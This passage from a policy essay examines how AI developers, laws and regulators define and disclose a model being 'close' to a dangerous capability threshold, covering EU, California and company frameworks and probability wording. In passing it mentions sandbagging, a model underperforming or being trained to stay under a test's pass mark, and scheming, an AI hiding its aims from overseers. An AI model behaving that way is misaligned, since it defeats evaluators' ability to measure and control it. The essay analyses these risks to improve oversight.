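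Anthropic considered a narrower question about Mythos 5.2 than the one in the policy. It judged that using this model internally did not double its overall research progress, but several models and a year of accumulated improvements could still have doubled it together. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay below the 2x threshold, because METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one released. He offers no direct evidence of this, and weakening one release wouldn't slow a company that was already working with a stronger internal model.

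### Disagreements about facts and about meaning

One way to separate the two is to imagine that Anthropic published all its data and forecasts.

| Question | Would full publication answer it? |
|---|---|
| How fast did index scores rise? | Mostly, apart from measurement error |
| How much of the acceleration came from AI? | Partly; it is a factual question, but METR's and Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret the data |
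| What speedup does Anthropic expect, and when? | Yes |
| Which earlier period is the baseline? | No |
| Which index measures "aggregate capabilities"? | No, though it would show how much the choice matters |
| How long must the faster rate last? | No |
| How likely must a doubling be before Anthropic has "observed" it? | No |
| How soon must an expected doubling come? | No |

Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the threshold has been met, and disagree mainly about whether the doubling has already happened. Their disagreement is partly factual, about how fast the company has progressed and why, and partly about whether an estimate of 1.9 with a wide interval counts as observing a doubling.

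The number has narrowed the argument over what Anthropic has already observed. Nobody claims that a speedup of 1.3 would be a doubling. A firmly measured speedup of 3 would be more than double on every comparison discussed here, including, if AI's share were still 80%, the one with the rate expected without AI. The answer depends on how the comparison is worded only for speedups in between, and all the recent estimates of Anthropic's progress are in that range.

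## What do laws and regulators require when a model nears a threshold?

Four texts differ in what they require of a developer whose model is close to a dangerous capability threshold. Some require the developer to act or to inform a regulator before the model crosses the threshold, but none clearly requires it to tell the public that the model is close. The four are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made around a summit in Seoul in 2024; the EU's AI Act; the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out one way to comply with the Act; and California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025.

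| Text | Is it binding? | Who sets the threshold? | What does nearness trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | The company, with outside input | Monitoring of how close a model is |
| AI Act | Yes | The law, as an amount of computation | A notice to the Commission once the developer knows a model will cross |
| Code of Practice | No, but following it helps to show compliance with the Act | The developer | Forecasts of the next crossing, and action if the risk will soon be unacceptable |
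| SB 53 | Yes | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer's own framework says so |

### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to check whether a model had breached a threshold, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach".

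Because these thresholds concern the risk that remains after safeguards, a model can move closer to one without becoming more capable, for example when someone publishes a reliable way around its safeguards. The commitments also let companies define thresholds by capability alone, so two companies could both keep the promise while one monitors how close its model is to a level of remaining risk and the other how close its model is to a level of capability.

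The commitments call for a way to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they don't define a unit for measuring how close it is. Companies must be open about how they carry out their promises, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. A company could therefore monitor closeness every week, publicly explain its method, and plausibly keep the results private.

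*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. It found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The median score on the study's criteria was about 18%, and a company that copied every leading practice among its peers would score 54%.

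### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as testing them for dangers, reporting serious incidents and protecting them from theft.

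A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition. Under Article 52, the two weeks also start when "it becomes known that it will be met", so the duty can begin before the model exists. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that because companies allocate computing power well in advance, they should estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

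This duty applies to models that are "close" in the sense of "crossing soon", as set out earlier, and a "small gap" alone does not trigger it. A developer that plans to use 9.9 × 10^24 operations is 1% short of the threshold and has nothing to report. One that plans to use 1.1 × 10^25 must give notice before it starts training. The first developer must still track its total, because the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model. Another 2 × 10^23 operations of fine-tuning would put that model over the threshold.

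The Act and the guidelines seem to set different standards of certainty. The Act refers to what the developer knows "will" happen, while the guidelines say notice may be due if the developer can foresee that a crossing is "reasonably likely". A developer that sees a 60% chance of passing 10^25 FLOP doesn't know that it will, but it might well have to give notice under the guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

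A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class even though it used enough computation to qualify. The developer may submit actual or forecast benchmark results, but it has the burden of proof and can't rely on its safeguards to make its case. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Under the Seoul approach, by contrast, good safeguards can keep a model away from the threshold.

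The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission infers that this threshold will change as the best models improve. Two equally capable models could therefore be classified differently if their developers notified the Commission two years apart. A model can also get further from the threshold without changing, because competitors release better models.

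The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026, and it can fine a developer that fails to notify it of a model when required.

### Forecasts and safety margins in the Code of Practice

Passing 10^25 operations brings a model under the Act's stricter rules, but shows little about which dangers the model poses. To address those dangers, the Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each major danger, based on what models can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so the developer always has a next tier that its model can be near.

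For each danger with tiers, the Code also requires a developer to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, it could comply by writing that it sees a 20% chance of reaching the next cybersecurity tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year. Such a forecast is much more informative than "approaching", and readers can score forecasts like this once the dates for enough of them have passed.

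The public may never see these forecasts. Developers must give the complete framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it. They have to publish only a summary, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The forecasts could also go out of date. The Code asks developers to keep the framework current, but the only fixed review interval is 12 months, long enough for the hypothetical developer in the earlier example to double its models' time horizon three times.

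The Code requires a developer to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for gains in capability after the assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that fail. The first two contributed to the eightfold margin worked out earlier for the invented developer. The Code doesn't set a size and requires only that the margin be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". A developer could choose a factor of two where a cautious critic would want eight, but it has to explain the choice to the AI Office in a report on the model.

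The Code's most direct rule about nearness applies when risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". The developer must then take measures to keep the risks acceptable before going further, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release. Because risk triggers the rule, a developer whose model is about to reach a new tier may not need to do anything more if its safeguards are already strong enough for that tier.

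The Code does not define "soon". A developer might take it to mean six months, because its report on a model must describe how it intends to develop the model over that period. It could also read the word as a year, because a review of the framework must consider how the developer expects to build and use its models over the next 12 months. The Code says its provisions should be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That favours the longer period if a safeguard takes more than six months to build.

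In the report on each model, the developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and must update the report if one of them occurs. The AI Office can then check something specific, such as whether the model has passed a stated score, even if people disagree about how close the model was beforehand.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a developer has complied with the Act. Of the four texts, though, the Code comes nearest to making developers define "close".

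### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

SB 53 applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started training one and intend to use that much. Like the EU's notification rule, it can cover a developer before its model is finished. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed only the EU's threshold.

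The law lets large developers set their own capability thresholds, but each must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law itself defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

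OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm than California sets for a catastrophe. For deaths and grave injuries, OpenAI's bar is in the thousands. An attack that seriously injured 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but not severe harm under OpenAI's. A model could therefore be well below a threshold designed around OpenAI's definition and still pose a catastrophic risk under California's. But a model able to help cause the smaller disaster may usually be able to help cause the larger one too, so the difference in definitions doesn't show that OpenAI's thresholds are too high for the law's purposes.

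SB 53 itself does not impose extra requirements when a model nears a threshold. But it requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, and an analysis published by the California Legislature lists failure to do so as grounds for a civil penalty. If OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, California could therefore penalise it for breaking its promise to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold.

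This gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can more easily enforce a commitment to act when a model comes within one doubling of a threshold than a promise to act "as appropriate." Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

California's government may learn that a model is near a threshold before the public does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can redact this summary to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and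 why.

### Sharp numbers and vague descriptions

A law can set a sharp rule, such as a speed limit, or a vague standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. In a 1992 economic analysis, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow framed this as a choice about when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of that work in advance if they write a rule. If they write a standard, the people subject to it have to predict what it will mean, and a court or regulator decides later. A rule usually takes more work to write but less to follow and apply, so it tends to be worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

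A precise capability rule for AI would take a great deal of work to write. Lawmakers would have to decide how many percentage points of uplift count, for which people, with which weapon and against which baseline, and then do the same for every other danger. Few companies build models this powerful, so by Kaplow's reasoning a standard looks better than a rule. A compute rule avoids most of this work because it doesn't try to describe the danger.

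A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. Suppose producing a certain dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^25 operations today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the worked example in Anthropic's policy, the same ability will take about 7 × 10^24 operations next year, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in the text as of July 27, 2026.

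The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that computation is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. One of its examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. The model exceeds that figure and can produce text, but it isn't general-purpose because it does just one job.

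The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott has argued that vagueness in a law isn't necessarily a defect, because a precise rule can produce arbitrary results where a vague one would let officials reach a sensible decision. For example, if the number always decided the matter, the law would treat the transcription model, a dictation tool, as a general-purpose model. But a vague description can be arbitrary too, since two regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same borderline model without either making a mistake.

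The AI Act combines a number with a description. A model above the number is presumed to belong in the stricter class, but its developer can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can also place a model below the number in that class. In practice, the number probably matters more than the description, because a debatable case won't overturn the presumption. The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call it into question.

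Starting January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year how the state's law defines the models and companies it covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These would also be good criteria for capability thresholds, but the review doesn't cover the thresholds that developers set for themselves.

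### Liability for a misleading "close"

SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also mustn't mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. These rules would probably cover a statement that a model is below or close to a threshold, if the threshold is meant to identify catastrophic risk. The wording covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance.

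A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a model was far from a threshold, but hadn't looked at the test results, would have acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably.

If the threshold is vague, the state could struggle to prove a statement false. Suppose a developer says that its model doesn't "significantly help" novices, and a trial later finds an uplift of 15 percentage points. The state would have a stronger case if the developer already had the trial result and left it out, because readers who knew the figure could have judged the claim for themselves.

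The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million cutoff. A California Assembly analysis records that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith defence.

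Investors in companies that sell shares in the United States can also sue over misleading risk warnings. Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, concern companies that warned something might happen when it already had.

The first, from 2021, involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google had discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that the risks it had described earlier, which included the possibility of such problems, had not materially changed. The court let the investors' claim over those reports go ahead, reasoning that a warning that a problem could happen may mislead people if it doesn't alert them that the problem may already have happened.

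In the second case, decided in 2023, Facebook had warned that its business could suffer if other companies misused its users' data. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused it. The Ninth Circuit majority allowed the claim even though the extent of the harm to Facebook wasn't yet known when it gave the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on the question. Both Ninth Circuit decisions concerned whether the investors had alleged enough to continue, so neither established that the company involved had misled anyone.

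Under this reasoning, a company that warns "we may cross the threshold" could mislead investors if it has privately concluded that it already has. Warning that "we may already have crossed it" would disclose that possibility. Whether a warning like Anthropic's "may imminently meet" is accurate depends on what the company knew and had concluded when it wrote the words.

A data leak is also a more definite event than a threshold crossing. Google could establish that its software had exposed private data, but a developer using the best available tests may still not know whether its model has crossed a threshold. A court would probably pay more attention to what the developer's staff had measured and decided than to where the threshold really was.

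These cases give companies a reason to warn of risks early and often, since investors rarely sue over a disclosed risk that never materialized. The word "may" in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence that a model is near a threshold than the same word in a system card, where the developer has less to gain from listing every possibility.

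## How do readers take such words, and what would make the statements checkable?

A reader told that a model "may imminently meet" a threshold has to guess how likely the writer thinks this is. Research on intelligence reports, climate reports and everyday language suggests that readers' guesses vary widely and often differ from what the writer meant. None of the studies described here tested statements about AI, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to such statements.

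### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for a few days after the estimate appeared. Kent said about 65% in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

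The board members had worked on the text together and thought they agreed. A company's safety panel could likewise agree to describe a model as "approaching" a threshold without noticing that its members disagreed about how close it was.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meanings. They started with eleven phrases, decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five.

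| Phrase | Chance that it is true or will happen |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He treated "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms for it, and "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", which meant about 75%. By these rules, Anthropic's "may imminently meet" gives no odds, and OpenAI's statement that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold means a probability of about 75%. But neither company was writing with Kent's table in mind, and most people probably took OpenAI to be more than 75% sure.

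"Cannot rule out" has a proper use under Kent's rules. A developer with no basis for estimating the odds should say only that a crossing is possible, though Kent warned that readers grow numb to "possible" if they see it too often in cases that don't matter. A developer with an estimate can be more helpful. The invented model from earlier has an 8% chance of having crossed the threshold, which falls under "almost certainly not" in Kent's table. Its developer could truthfully say either that the model has almost certainly not crossed the threshold or that it cannot rule out a crossing, though the two statements would produce very different headlines.

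Kent never got his table into general use. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others thought it gave language a "bogus precision". A shared vocabulary may be realistic for only a few words. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### The climate panel's words

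The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, publishes definitions of the probability terms it uses. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Researchers can therefore check whether readers understand the words as the panel intends.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por had volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probability each one conveyed. The answers differed considerably from the panel's definitions, even among volunteers who could consult them. The volunteers' existing views also affected how they read the words.

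A larger 2014 study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 25 samples of people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages. It found that laypeople took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, giving "very likely" too low a number and "very unlikely" too high a one. When the researchers printed the number range beside the word, people's answers moved towards the intended meaning, and they distinguished the terms better.

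If the same thing happens with AI, a developer that writes "very unlikely to have crossed" and means 5% could leave readers thinking 20% or 30%. A glossary at the back of the system card probably wouldn't prevent this, since the volunteers who had the panel's definitions still misread the terms. The developer would have to put the number next to the phrase.

The range can be narrower than the one in the standard definition. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow it where the data allow, for instance by writing "Likely (65%–75%)". He also argued that giving both a word and a number would suit readers with different preferences.

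Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that IPCC authors responded differently to the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta wanted the panel to consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing wording and raised no serious objection. But Kent's colleagues hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either. When people each read a phrase in their own way, they have no reason to object to it, so a lack of objections doesn't show that they agree on what it means.

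### Which way a phrase points

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a friend with migraines should try a new treatment. Some heard that there was "some possibility" it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. People matched both phrases to a probability of roughly 30%, but most recommended the treatment after hearing the first and only a minority after hearing the second. The first phrase draws attention to the treatment working, and the second to its failing.

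OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High and that it could not rule this out. Both phrases describe the same state of knowledge, but a journalist would probably reassure readers by quoting only the first and worry them by quoting only the second.

Teigen also found that people tend to think an outcome was probable if it came close to happening, sometimes more probable than what actually happened. But closeness and probability are different. If a roulette ball stops in the slot next to a player's number, she almost won, though her chance before the spin was 1 in 37, the same as for any other number. A football team that had an 80% chance of winning but lost 5–0 did not almost win. So when a developer reports that a model "almost passed" a test, it is describing how far the model fell short, but readers may think the model is likely to have the dangerous ability.

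### Would independent evaluators agree?

Putting numbers beside the words helps only if people can later check whether the numbers were right, which requires agreeing on what counts as crossing the threshold. In 2023, the UK government recommended wording thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them (quoted in Pistillo 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*).

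A developer could test this by giving the same evidence to two panels that don't confer. The test would be informative only if it included plenty of models near the line. If most of the models were easy cases, and each panel judged 20 models and put two over the line, the panels could agree about 16 of the 20 even if they picked no models in common.

Agreement on whether a model meets a limit also isn't enough to show how dangerous the model is. In 2025, xAI set numerical limits for its models, including that they should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Any two evaluators with the questions could agree on whether a model met that limit. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, points out that xAI didn't connect its limits to any particular way of causing harm. A model that meets the limit by refusing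 to answer may also know all the answers, so the limit shows little about its ability.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Most companies don't give evaluators even that much to agree on. The details in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* help explain its finding that vague commitments make companies' decisions hard to predict. Researchers from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%.

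Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds. All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. Many promises contained phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so even someone who knew a model's exact test results often couldn't tell what the company had promised to do about them.

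OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is closer to numerical than most. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The fifth is exact, but people could still disagree about what counts as a generation and how many months "several" means.

The scores have limits. SaferAI's researchers judged companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. They also gave credit for having a threshold without checking whether it was sensible. And they assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten.

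### Naming the skills that come first

Pistillo suggests replacing loosely worded thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. These skills are linked in a chain from basic abilities to catastrophic ones. A developer could treat one of the later skills as a "penultimate" red line and act when a model reached it. He sketches such a chain for scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers.

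A list like this would make "close" easier to check. A developer could name the five of seven listed skills that a model has, instead of just calling it close to a cybersecurity threshold. Pistillo would also have the developer prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in its setting. If a model had certain skills and the developer couldn't make that argument, the developer would pause.

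Like the rule-out tests described earlier, the list would be more useful for clearing models than for showing how dangerous they are, because a model with every listed skill might still be unable to combine them. Having five skills out of seven doesn't put a model five sevenths of the way to the threshold. A skill that looks necessary may also turn out not to be. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and a model that can't find new software flaws may be able to buy or look up old ones.

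Pistillo acknowledges a more practical objection, that experts may not understand AI abilities well enough to agree on a list, or may take too long. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years. He answers that companies could start with the parts they already agree on, through a faster body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leave formal standards for later. That seems workable for cybersecurity, where experts know the stages of an attack well, but harder for AI research, where nobody has yet seen the dangerous outcome.

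### Probabilities in place of labels

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes vague words such as "meaningful" and the treatment of a threshold as a strict yes-or-no point. It calls for numerical thresholds with stated uncertainty, partly so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. A few companies have moved in that direction. Magic, for example, set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks for an expert.

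The main proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model can find new software flaws, and each arrow shows that one thing affects the likelihood of another. Experts supply the starting probabilities where data are scarce. When new evidence is added, the network updates every probability that depends on it.

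A very small invented network shows how this works:

1. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can find serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems.
2. If it can, there is a 60% chance that it can also turn them into working attacks without help.
3. If it can do both, there is an 80% chance that it can do so in enough systems to cross the threshold.

The chance that the model has crossed is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. If a test confirms that the model can find such flaws, the first figure becomes 100% and the overall chance rises to 48%. A further test would then raise the chance to 80% if it shows that the model can also build the attacks alone, or lower it to zero if it shows that the model always needs help.

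A developer could truthfully say "We can't rule it out" at 24%, 48% or 80%. Publishing the network would show readers which of these the developer meant and which test could change its mind, and would let readers who disagreed put in their own figures. Jackson and colleagues would go further than this example by adding nodes for attackers, safeguards and damage, so that the result was a probability of harm and not only of ability.

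They acknowledge several difficulties. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and companies that sell security products may exaggerate the threats. People who build such networks often simplify reality by assuming that each step either succeeds or fails. Someone also has to keep revising the network as attackers and defences change. There is no record of past catastrophes to check the network against, but they suggest testing whether it would have predicted new incidents as these occur.

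Building a network also doesn't settle what a vague word means. In the example, the 80% in the third step mixes doubt about how many systems the model can break into with doubt about how many are "enough", so the developer should specify how many are enough before building the network. Jackson and colleagues similarly regard the meaning of "intolerable" risk as a question for society that statistics can't settle.

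### False precision, gaming and dangerous detail

Kent's critics would say that 24% suggests knowledge nobody has. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce only a very broad range. But a developer can publish the broad range. Readers can see from "between 5% and 40%" how little the developer knows, which they can't see from "may". A broad range can also be enough for a decision. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth their cost above a 1% chance, so any probability from 5% to 40% would justify using them.

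Outsiders can also check numerical forecasts for false precision, which they can't do with a word like "approaching". If a developer made 20 forecasts at 30%, about six should come true. If 15 did, its forecasts were far too low, and readers could adjust for that next time.

A more serious worry is that a developer that knows the exact pass mark can game the test by training a model to stay just under it, or by putting less effort into bringing out the model's abilities. One remedy is to publish the pass mark but let an outside evaluator choose the test problems and keep them secret. The evaluator should also do its own work to bring out the model's abilities.

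A company can also change its thresholds. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. According to the SaferAI researchers, Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework once gave the example of AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Both changes may have had good reasons, but the researchers object that the companies didn't give them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. People did notice that the numbers were gone, whereas a company can reinterpret a vague threshold without publishing anything.

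Some details are dangerous to publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta withholds the steps for carrying out its threat scenarios, and that Anthropic's 2025 policy described a list of worrying weapons capabilities that the company shared only with selected organisations. Even a bare list of results could help an attacker. If a developer reported that its model was excellent at one stage of making a weapon and useless at another, an attacker would know where to use the model and where to look for other help.

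A developer can keep such details private and still make a checkable claim. It could publish the overall probability and the date, and give the full reasoning to a government institute or outside reviewer. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the private document, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a single word. Once the details were no longer dangerous, the developer could release the document, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that it hadn't been rewritten.

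### One statement, rewritten

Suppose a developer announces: "Our newest model is approaching our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and we cannot rule out that it may soon meet it." This could have several of the six meanings of "close" set out earlier, and almost nothing that happened afterwards would prove it wrong. A checkable version might read:

> We expect one of our models to cross our cyber threshold soon, but we don't think Model K has crossed it. To cross, a model must pass three tests without human help. Model K passed the first by finding serious unknown flaws in 13 of 20 well-defended programs (the pass mark is 10). It failed the second, turning flaws we supply into working attacks (8 of 20; the pass mark is 10), and the third, completing an attack on a simulated company network (2 of 10 attempts; the pass mark is 5). We think there is about a 5% chance that Model K would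 already pass all three with better tools or prompting. If we continue training as planned, we think there is a 40% chance that one of our models will pass all three tests by June 30, 2027. Our forecasters' individual estimates ranged from 25% to 60%. An outside laboratory will test our best model that month, using targets we haven't seen, and will publish the result by July 31. We would raise our estimate to about 70% if Model K passed the second test with better tools. We would lower it to about 15% if our next model, due in February, completed no more than two of ten network attacks.

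The developer has chosen the "soon" reading and stated it separately from two other claims, that Model K is below the threshold and that better elicitation probably wouldn't change this. Readers can see that the model is well short on the third test, which the word "approaching" would have hidden. They can also see how much the forecasters disagreed. Kent's board never published how much its members disagreed, because it didn't know.

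Anyone can score the forecast in July 2027. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if a model crosses the threshold and 0.16 if none does, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 every time. A single score shows very little, but a developer that published a forecast like this with every model would soon have a record. The developer couldn't improve that record by choosing when to apply a label, because the outside laboratory decides whether a model has passed.

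The forecast includes the condition "if we continue training as planned" because heeding a warning can prevent what it predicts. If the developer heeded the warning and paused for six months to build safeguards, its models would probably not cross the threshold by June, and without the condition the forecast would wrongly look too high. With the condition, a pause voids the forecast. A developer could abuse this by pausing briefly whenever a forecast was going badly, so it should say in advance how long a pause must last to void the forecast.

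For a biological threshold, the developer would have to leave out most of the first paragraph. It could still say that the model had failed at least one necessary test, without saying which, and it could give the probability, the date and the name of the reviewer who had seen the omitted material.
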